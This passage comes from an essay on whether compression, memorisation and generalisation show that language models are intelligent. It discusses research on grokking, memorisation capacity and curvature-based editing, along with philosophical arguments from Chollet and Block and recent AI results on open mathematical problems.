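Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight keeps its size only if the training examples keep pushing it back up. The rotation method can reach the same accuracy as the stored answers with smaller weights, so once it works, weight decay can gradually remove the stored answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives a similar account, in which the network learns the general method slowly but training eventually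 favours it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same phases in networks that learned other mathematical operations.

So gradient training can replace thousands of separate sums with one rule by more or less literally pruning weights. As in the dot experiment with tiny networks, the sudden improvement followed a long build-up that wasn't visible in performance.

### Whether the pruning is necessary

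Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some other regularisation. Too much weight decay is also harmful. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23 with varying learning rates and weight decay. In its examples, a network with a weight decay of about 0.00003 memorised the training sums, one with 0.0001 went on to generalise, and one with 0.001 learned the training sums and then lost them.

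*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which other networks grokked without weight decay, and even while their weights were growing.

Memorisation doesn't have to come first, either. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, and also timed how long each size took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Larger models memorised faster. By their fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes to memorise random data that fill 10% of its capacity, and about 1,000 if the data fill 40%.

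Many of the smaller models generalised without any delay, even when they had room to store all the answers, because they learned the general method before they could have finished memorising. Larger models memorised the answers first and learned the general method later. With larger moduli, which provide more training examples, no model size showed a delay in all ten runs. A network can therefore learn a rule without first memorising all the answers, and a long period of memorisation may just mean that it had a lot of room and few examples.

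### Measuring the network's complexity

Smaller weights don't necessarily mean a shorter description. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tried to measure something closer to L(M), the length of the model. Running the raw weights through a file compressor reveals almost nothing about this length, because most of the file is random noise left over from the start of training. The researchers therefore first rounded the weights and replaced large tables of them with smaller approximations, going as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount. Compressing the result gave estimates 30 to 40 times smaller than compressing the raw weights.

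In networks that generalised, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks began to get new sums right. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. Weight decay shrinks weights, but a small weight can still hold a lot of fine detail, and weight decay alone left the networks more complex than a combination of weight decay, random noise and a direct penalty on complexity.

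This is good evidence that training can shorten a model while it keeps fitting the same data. The exact sizes mean less, because the main experiments allowed the loss to change by up to 1. If the loss was measured with natural logarithms, that would let the probability of a correct answer drop from nearly 100% to 37%. The rise and fall also appeared with other limits. Even the simplest networks were too complex for the theory to guarantee any accuracy on new sums, although they solved those sums perfectly.

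### Delayed generalisation in a large model

A large language model sees most of its training text only about once, so it has no small set of examples to store and later replace. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless looked for a similar delay in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, using ten copies saved during training. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. Scores on related questions in mathematics, coding and other areas tended to improve only later, and at different times for different groups of texts.

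OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the model began sending those texts through more similar sequences of experts. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was finding structure the texts share.

This is much weaker evidence than the experiments with modular arithmetic. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may be good at predicting a text before training on it, so "memorised" may only mean "easy to predict". They also grouped the test questions by the point after which the model always answered them correctly, which guarantees that each group's score jumps at some point. They concentrated on texts whose loss settled early, which makes the jump more likely to come after the loss settles. They didn't identify any stored answers that a rule had replaced. Conklin and colleagues measured a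 gradual loss of unhelpful information in OLMo 2, which is better evidence that a large model prunes information, though it doesn't show a rule replacing stored answers either.

### How many bits a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. Random sequences have no regularities to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorising them.

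The models stored small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 14 gigabytes of Llama 2's weights could hold only about 3 gigabytes of information.

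Other estimates are lower. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that a model can store 2 bits per parameter for facts it has seen 1,000 times, and 1 bit for facts it has seen 100 times. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter in their small transformers.

Even at the highest estimate, a model's capacity is small compared with its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens. That is far too little to store most of the correlations in the text, but enough for 700 million facts of 40 bits each, such as the name of a small town's mayor.

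### Separating memorisation from generalisation

A low loss on ordinary text may come from memorisation or from general knowledge. Morris and colleagues give the example of asking a model for 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can do the arithmetic doesn't need to have stored the answer.

To separate the two, they compare the model with a reference model that has trained on a much wider range of text. The number of memorised bits in a text x is

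max(0, log₂ [p_model(x) / p_reference(x)])

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and a second model needs 150, the second model has memorised 50 bits. If both need 150, the second model has memorised nothing, however well it predicts the passage.

Morris and colleagues trained models on web text from which they had removed duplicates. On small datasets, the models memorised until they reached their capacity. Once the data exceeded that capacity, they memorised less of each passage and began to predict new text better, possibly because a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages. Morris and colleagues call this change grokking, but they found it by comparing models trained on different amounts of data, whereas Nanda and colleagues followed one network over time. Song and Ye's smaller networks generalised even though they had spare capacity,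 so a shortage of capacity can't be the only reason that networks generalise.

Models trained on the largest datasets could still complete some of their training passages word for word. They completed passages that weren't in their training data about as often, so this wasn't memorisation. Real training data contain some passages many times, and models do memorise some of those.

Another limitation is that the method counts whatever both models have stored as generalisation, because the reference model has also trained on the text in question. That would include "Paris is the capital of France", and also any correlation that both models store separately when a simpler rule could produce it. The method can detect details peculiar to one set of texts, but it can't show whether a model has eliminated its redundant correlations, which is the harder half of step 4.

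### Finding memorised text by curvature

Another approach is to remove memorised text from a model's weights and see which abilities the model loses. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in some direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change stops the model from reciting the passage accurately. These directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 1. Averaged over many texts, directions used for memorised passages therefore look flatter than directions that many texts share.

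The researchers estimated this average curvature from about 20 million tokens. They split weight matrices in three of the model's 32 layers into components, kept those that together made up 60% of the curvature, and set the rest to zero. The method doesn't require a list of passages to remove, although they used memorised passages to choose the layers.

Given 64 tokens from a memorised passage, the model could produce the next 48 exactly for 99.9% of the passages tested before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the edit, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which learns from a list of passages to remove, left the model able to continue 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model compress ordinary text less well. Judging by its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction, it needed about 0.26 more bits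 per token, a rise of 6%.

### What else the edit removes

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions answered from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model lost the most accuracy on rare facts. Its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. It could still set up an arithmetic problem. On a question about the sheep in three cities, its reasoning matched the unedited model's word for word until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

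Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model has memorised such sums or has a precise method for them that uses specialised weights. Average curvature depends on how many texts use a component, and few texts in a general sample require addition. The rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found is a general rule for its task, but inside a language model it too might have low average curvature, and the edit might delete it along with the memorised quotations. The edit separates widely used components from rarely used ones, which only partly matches the difference between rules and stored answers.

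The scores for logic may also be less robust than they look. Guessing gets 50% on a task with two possible answers, so a model that dropped from 60% to 57% would keep 95% of its score but lose 30% of its advantage over guessing. Merullo and colleagues also give an example in which the edit supposedly improved the model's reasoning. The model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The edited model answers correctly, but only after wrongly evaluating "False or not (True)" as true and then combining the parts in the wrong order.

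The same technique had a clearer benefit in an image classifier. The researchers had given 10% of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing coincidental correlations helped the classifier, as expected from step 2, whereas much of what the edit removed from the language model was true and useful.

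### Karpathy's cognitive core

If a model can still reason after its memorised text is removed, perhaps it could be built to keep the reasoning without most of the memorised text. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described such a "cognitive core" to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a model trained to predict internet text picks up knowledge and, separately, develops methods for solving problems. He wants to keep the methods and remove much of the knowledge. He thinks models rely on that knowledge too much and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He suggested that a core with a billion parameters might be enough, and that it would look up the facts it needed.

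Karpathy thinks people benefit from being bad at memorising because it forces them to look for general patterns. Willison (2025) quotes his example of memorisation being a drawback in models. Coding models kept misunderstanding an unusual program Karpathy was writing because they remembered the typical ways of doing things.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepts that carrying less knowledge would save computation but doubts that knowledge gets in the way. He also doubts that it can be fully separated from intelligence, since someone equally clever who knew far less would in practice be "kind of dumb". Even looking things up requires knowing enough to recognise what to look for. Achille and Soatto also advised keeping as much information as possible, in case a later problem needs it.

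Merullo and colleagues' results partly support Karpathy, because the edited model could still use text it was given. But it kept roughly 80% of its score on questions answered from memory, so it was far from a core without knowledge. If memory had been a serious distraction, the edit should also have improved the model's reasoning noticeably, but the largest gain was 6%. The loss of arithmetic is also a practical problem, though a calculator would help.

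The disagreement is partly about degree. Karpathy concedes that a model needs some basic knowledge to think without constantly looking things up. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a core with a billion parameters could still hold 450 megabytes, enough for a lot of basic knowledge. Karpathy also thinks the core would probably learn from a much better model rather than directly from internet text, so even if the finished core needed few facts, its development might depend on a model that had stored many.

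### Perfect outputs from a disorderly network

All of this assumes that a model's general abilities are reasonably well organised once the memorised material is gone. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that this assumption may be wrong. They suspect that standard training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, such as separate ways of counting bricks and counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

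Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from each generation. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. One picture was a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in a network of the same structure and trained it in the standard way to reproduce the skull. Its picture looks identical to the original.

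The networks are very different inside. In the original, activity is symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, activity is irregular and becomes symmetrical only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the whole picture. The copy apparently stores the left and right halves separately, so it fails to remove the redundant correlation between them, and nobody could detect this from the picture.

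Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the copy when they combined its neurons in other ways, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. These tests address the objection that the copy might be just as orderly under a different combination of neurons.

The comparison has other weaknesses as evidence about language models. The skull exists because an orderly network drew it and people liked the result, so a neat solution was certain to be available. The copy also trained on every pixel, so it had no missing part of the picture to predict and gained nothing by learning the symmetry. The modular addition network trained on only 30% of the sums, and learned one method for all of them through standard training with weight decay. A language model also has to handle text it hasn't seen, so it benefits from using the same method for many cases.

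Kumar and colleagues give examples of odd behaviour in language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They concede that larger models make such errors less often, but argue that the disorder may remain. The skull shows that this is possible, so only evidence from inside the models could settle the matter.

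Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, offer the most useful reply so far. They trained a second network to reconstruct the main network's internal activity from a compressed version. They then trained the main network both to do its task and to make its activity easy to reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular activity, so gradient training doesn't inevitably produce disorder.

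On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with weight decay and this extra pressure to make its internal activity more compressible typically generalised in about a twelfth as many training steps as one trained with weight decay alone. This counts only the main network's steps. Because the researchers changed compressibility deliberately, the result supports a link between compression and generalisation more directly than a correlation across finished models would. However, it comes from a tiny network with a single exact rule to find, and Sheppard and colleagues leave language models to future work.

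## The argument that usefulness does not show intelligence

The sceptic argues that a system can do a job well without doing it intelligently, much as two networks can draw the same skull when one is orderly inside and the other is a mess. This alone wouldn't show that language models lack intelligence, because it only removes a popular reason for thinking they have it. To reach step 5, the sceptic must also say what intelligence requires besides success and show that the models lack it. Defenders of the argument have proposed that an intelligent system must reuse a few ideas, learn efficiently, or process information in a suitably rich way.

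### Calculators and mathematicians

Krakauer and colleagues compare language models with calculators. A calculator contains many efficient methods and is better at arithmetic than any person, but we don't call it intelligent. They say this is because it can't draw analogies between its methods or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic but can do both. Physicists, for example, use the inverse square law for gravity, electric forces and sound. In each case, doubling the distance cuts the strength to a quarter.

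Doing "more with less" means explaining more and more with a modest set of ideas. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that language models instead do "more with more", adding new ideas for each new ability. They cite researchers at Anthropic who traced the computations inside a model. Even for simple requests, the researchers apparently needed an enormous diagram of causes to describe those computations faithfully.

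They treat the question of whether the models are intelligent as one about emergence. In their sense, a property emerges when the parts of a system become organised so that a short description, which ignores most details of the parts, still predicts what the system will do. This is why engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics. They use the term when at least some of these conditions hold:

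- **Scaling:** adding components produces a new organisation that has a short description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes abruptly, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
- **Compression:** the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a set of building blocks that can express the regularities in its data.
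- **Generalisation:** abilities gained on one task help with different tasks.

Test scores alone can't establish that a model is intelligent. In one comparison, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Some researchers call such jumps emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues reply that training may have programmed the skill into the largest model. They want evidence from inside the model, such as a few internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights. They count Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as a possible example, but doubt it is as compact as it first seemed. They add that a few words of instruction can reorganise how a person's brain represents a task, and that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model.

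Some small networks meet several of the conditions. The network that learned addition modulo 113 used five frequencies as building blocks, and one formula describes roughly how it scores every possible answer. So training can produce a system that handles many cases with a few components, at least on one task. It is unclear how far large models do this across many subjects.

### Thrift in energy, size and examples

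Krakauer and colleagues also reserve the word "intelligence" for learning and solving problems quickly, with few ideas and "a minimal expenditure of energy". Their own example counts against the energy requirement, because a calculator with a small solar cell multiplies large numbers using far less energy than a person does. If saving energy made a system intelligent, the calculator would be more intelligent than the person, at least at multiplication. But the calculator has no way to reuse its methods.

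The requirement to be compact may also reflect human limits. Krakauer and colleagues write that compact solutions are the hallmark of intelligence "for our cognitively limited species", and Queloz and Beckmann trace the compactness of human understanding to limited memory and the need to teach. A being with a vast memory and no need to teach would have less reason to be compact. If it could solve every problem that people can, and many that they can't, it would be odd to call it unintelligent because its solutions weren't compact.

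The need to learn from few examples is harder to dismiss as a human quirk. When a new disease has affected only ten patients, even a doctor with unlimited memory has only ten cases to learn from. Any learner that meets something new has few examples of it, however much energy or storage the learner has.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they couldn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

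The definition has a formal version based on Kolmogorov complexity, K. Prior knowledge is the share of the information in the shortest good solution that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant information that is new to the system when it arrives, so noise doesn't count. The difficulty of generalising is

K(solution | training solution) / K(solution)

The "solution" is the shortest program that does well enough on the final test, and the "training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. The vertical bar means "given". If the solution is 1,000 bits long and producing it from the training solution takes another 300 bits, the difficulty is 0.3. If the training solution already passes the test, the difficulty is zero or close to it.

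Chollet argues that skill alone does not show intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying prior knowledge or training data. He describes a table that stores situations with the right action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game, but it would never get better at generalising.

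OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Someone who played eight hours a day for ten years would have a little over three years of practice. The program could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, within days people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

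Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that could also have helped them learn many other things. A programmer who writes a chess program uses such an ability too, but Chollet argues that the finished program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

### What the definition says about compression

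Chollet's definition supports the compression view less than one might expect, because it hardly penalises a system for storing knowledge that is irrelevant to the task. Remembering the mayors of thousands of small towns would barely lower a model's score for learning a new kind of puzzle. So a sceptic can't use this definition to object to a language model just because it has accumulated a huge number of correlations.

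Chollet also argues that compressing past behaviour can leave a learner unprepared for the future. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short rule, that only positive numbers are true, fits both examples. The next number is −0.1, and it is labelled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

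This shows that a learner can lose something useful by keeping only the shortest rule, but not that storing examples is generally better. If the label of −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the stored examples would have misled the learner. We can't tell which method is better without knowing something about the world that produced the labels.

To apply the definition to a language model, we have to decide what counts as the learner. Chollet treats the training procedure for a game-playing network as the intelligent system and the finished network as its product. By analogy, a finished language model would be a product too, made by a procedure that needs trillions of tokens. But the finished model can learn a task from instructions or a few examples in a prompt, so we could instead treat the model as the learner and its training as prior knowledge. Prior knowledge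 counts against a learner only if it is relevant to the task, so a model that quickly learned a task unlike anything in its training text would score well. Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test this kind of learning in people and machines.

### Objections to the definition

The formal version has a technical fault. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that changing the programming language can turn an easy generalisation into a hard one. Suppose the difficulty is 1/100 in one language, and every program needs an extra million bits in another. The difficulty then becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. The formula also uses the lengths of the shortest programs, which no program can estimate to within a fixed error. Gurevich accepts that researchers could agree on a language with little built into it, and doesn't think the informal idea depends on the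 formula.

Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but also doubts that the informal idea is a complete account of it. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real phenomenon the definition describes, since people use the word "intelligence" for many different things. For example, an elderly mathematician may learn new software slowly but solve hard problems by drawing on a lifetime of knowledge. Most people would call her intelligent because she solves those problems, but Chollet's definition discounts her solutions because they rely on prior knowledge.

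Chollet offers this definition as a guide for research, not as the "one true" definition. That is a reasonable defence, but it limits what the sceptic can conclude from the definition. A model that does badly by it is an inefficient learner, but could still be intelligent in some other ordinary sense.

### A table of every conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine and a person each hold a typed conversation with a judge. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass despite having no intelligence.

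The machine's programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour where one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the judge types. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

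Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. A more ordinary example is someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. That person's brilliant play isn't evidence of their intelligence.

The table lacks what Block calls "richness" of processing, though he can't say exactly what that is. He doesn't need to, since one clear case of sensible behaviour without intelligence is enough for his conclusion. But the sceptic also needs to show that compression is what the table lacks and that language models lack it too, and the example shows neither.

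### Why the table could not exist

By Block's own rough estimate, the list would contain 10^1,500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that a judge could type more than 10^367 different things in a single turn, even with limits on length and vocabulary. For 50 exchanges, he puts the size of the table at about 10^17,500 entries. (His own figures actually multiply to about 10^18,350, but neither table would fit in the universe.)

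Block replies that the machine's size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means, so the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly, but not to someone who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence. Footprints in snow are good evidence that someone walked past, even though a machine could in principle have stamped them. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot similarly read Turing as making a claim only about the actual world.

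The size of the table also shows that language models must compress to some extent. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the highest estimate of what small models can store, a model with a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 trillion bits. Even at one bit per reply, it could store fewer than 10^13 replies, while there are more than 10^367 possibilities for the judge's opening remark alone. A model that replies sensibly to most of what people might type must therefore construct its replies from something that many of them have in common.

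This rules out a pure table, but it is far from showing a small, coherent model. What people type is much less varied than what they could type, so a system could handle much of it by storing common exchanges and adapting the closest one, like Chollet's table for video games. Othello-GPT also compresses its games, apparently with a large collection of imperfect rules.

Some philosophers would change the test to exclude the table. McDermott mentions that David Dowe and Alan Hájek propose also requiring a program to be reasonably small, so that it must compress information about the world. Block considers a similar requirement, that a machine avoid an explosive growth in computation. He replies that adopting it would concede his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks that some machines that don't think would still pass, such as one that predicts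 a person's replies by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. The laws of physics that this machine follows are very compact, although the particles' starting positions would take a lot of space to record. Block admits that he hasn't fully argued that this machine would be unintelligent.

### Turning a program into a table

McDermott argues that even the table might be intelligent. Suppose a program of ordinary size models the mind of a woman called Aunt Bertha so well that we would call it intelligent. It reads a question, works out a reply, and repeats. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing a repeated step with several written-out copies. If they did this for every possible question, then for every possible follow-up, and so on for an hour of conversation, they would end up with Block's table. The program would give the same replies after each rewrite, and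 McDermott finds no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent.

The two ends of a range can differ even if there is no sharp boundary between them. Taking grains of sand from a heap one at a time eventually leaves no heap, though no single grain makes the difference.

A more serious problem is that something has to work out each reply before the table can store it in place of the instructions for working it out. Completing the table therefore means doing the Bertha program's thinking in advance for every possible question and recording the results. McDermott uses much the same argument to exclude tables written by human actors, which he says would only pass on the actors' thoughts after a delay.

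Compressing the table back into the Bertha program leaves the replies unchanged for the whole hour, so it isn't obvious what brevity has added. The table's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest possible description, is also barely greater than the program's, because a short program could generate the entire table by running the Bertha program on every possible question. If intelligence depended on that length, the table would be about as intelligent as the program. Someone who defends step 1 therefore has to measure compression by the form in which the system actually stores its knowledge.

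The best reason to count the stored form is that a program can use the same parts for many replies. If Bertha's neighbour moves away, one change to the program's memory can correct every reply about the neighbour, whereas an editor would have to correct the table entry by entry. When the hour is over, the table has no replies left, while the program can carry on. Both advantages appear only when something happens that the table's makers didn't prepare for. Reuse helps the system handle new cases, and brevity is valuable here as a sign of reuse.

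### Competence as the thing that matters

One could also deny that intelligence requires anything beyond competence. Queloz and Beckmann discuss the philosopher Philipp Koralus, who holds that competence is the part of the notion of understanding worth caring about. If the same is true of intelligence, a system that handles a wide variety of new cases is intelligent whatever happens inside it, and broad usefulness is part of what "intelligence" means. Many existing definitions suggest this view. Chollet reports that Legg and Hutter condensed about 70 of them into a single statement about achieving goals in a wide range of environments.

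Queloz and Beckmann object that competence concerns what someone does, while understanding concerns how their mind is organised. Competence can also come from things other than understanding, as with Achilles, who was formidable in battle largely because of his strength, speed and reflexes. They argue that we look for signs of understanding because a person's past record is a limited guide to how they will cope with new situations.

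This reason is weaker for machines, because researchers can give a model thousands of problems in an afternoon. If understanding matters mainly as a sign of reliable competence, we need that sign less when we can test competence directly and extensively. But the problems have to include the kinds the model will be given later, and thousands of similar questions aren't enough.

Being useful across many subjects doesn't show intelligence either. A search engine is useful in almost every subject because it finds answers that people have written, but few people would call it intelligent for that. Koralus's view doesn't imply that it is, since competence in his sense has to extend to new cases.

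### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The sceptic is right that usefulness on familiar tasks is weak evidence of intelligence, but the same reasoning implies that success on unfamiliar tasks is stronger evidence. Suppose a system that only stores answers would pass a familiar exam 90% of the time, and a system that can work answers out would pass 95% of the time. A pass would barely help to tell them apart. On an unfamiliar problem, their chances of answering correctly might be 2% and 50%, so a correct answer would be 25 times as likely from the second system.

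Krakauer and colleagues can accept this because they count success on qualitatively different tasks as generalisation. Chollet can too, because his definition is about learning new tasks. Block's table seems to be an exception, since it has a sensible reply to even the strangest question, but it does so only by containing every possible conversation, which no real machine can store.

Truly unfamiliar tasks are hard to find. Chollet argues that a task has to be new to the system's developers as well, because developers who know a test in advance can build in the knowledge it requires or collect training data for it. Even a language model's developers may not know whether its trillions of tokens of training text include a similar problem.

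## The record of language models on new problems

An open problem in mathematics is about as unfamiliar as a task can be. Nobody had solved it when the model was trained, so the training text can't contain the solution, though it can contain useful methods. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that not long ago people mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

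### Counting the solved problems

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Of the top 300, 95 were solved during 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI, according to a passage of the analysis quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

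Ranking by mentions has the advantage that AI companies didn't choose the list. But a count of solved problems doesn't show how often the models fail. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a better guide to that. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed it within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the model produced results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Of the 372, 63% were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems.

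djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues got a similar figure for the October release, 78 out of 372, or 21%. These figures are evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. If most AI results were counterexamples, the models might be doing little more than fast trial and error. For example, a computer could refute the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes by checking one number after another until it found an exception, while a proof would have to cover infinitely many numbers.

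This is weaker evidence of insight than it sounds. Some counterexamples take as much theory as a proof, because showing that a strange object breaks the rule can be very hard. A general proof can also come out of a long search. The figures rule out only the simplest version of the suspicion.

### How much searching the models did

The cost of the results is more informative. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the October results took between 1 and 20 million tokens, at a cost of $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open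 Mathematics Problems*.

If a proof is 20,000 tokens long, 20 million tokens are enough for 1,000 complete drafts, so a method that only wrote drafts and checked them would need about one in 1,000 to be right. A program typing at random would never come close to that rate. The model can do better by abandoning bad approaches early, but it still needs information about which approaches are worth starting. Achille and Soatto's theorem about search also implies that a solver this fast must already have had relevant information.

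After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). This popular comparison is fair as a comment on how mathematicians feel, but it is misleading about how the models solve problems. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, won by a search that examined about 200 million positions every second. These models can't have used that kind of search, because the October model's entire work on a typical problem contained at most a tenth as many tokens as Deep Blue examined positions in one second.

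Most of the searching may have happened before the model saw the problem. During reinforcement learning a model practises on huge numbers of problems, so it could start a new one with thousands of tested tricks. Solving a new problem with little computation is therefore compatible with having either a few deep ideas or an enormous collection of shallow ones.

### The Fourier transform

The proofs should help decide between these possibilities. One striking proof concerns the Fourier transform, which computes the strength of each of N frequencies in a signal, such as a sound recording, from N measurements. Each strength is a weighted sum of all N measurements, so the obvious method takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about N log N. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

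On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that the true minimum is

N × √(log N)

give or take arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that this holds for linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available and the cost is the number of steps. For a million measurements the logarithm is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. So the gain is at most a factor of four or five, and that ignores constants which may be huge. Nobody will replace the software in MRI scanners because of it.

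The proof that so few steps are enough begins with a simpler relative, the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which uses only plus and minus signs. For two numbers a and b, it gives a + b and a − b. The transform can be written as a product of many operators, each of which multiplies by +1 or −1. Applying them one at a time is slow, so the proof uses a method that handles many inputs together, with a polynomial that gives almost all of the results exactly. The polynomial's degree is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of operators, so four times as many operators only double the degree. The few wrong results can be identified in advance, and a separate calculation corrects them.

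Coin tosses illustrate how a square root like this can arise. A product of 10,000 signs is +1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. A polynomial that computes the product from the number of minus signs needs degree 10,000 to be right for every count from 0 to 10,000. But if the signs are like coin tosses, the number of minus signs is between 4,800 and 5,200 more than 99.99% of the time, and a polynomial of degree 400 can be right for all 401 counts in that range.

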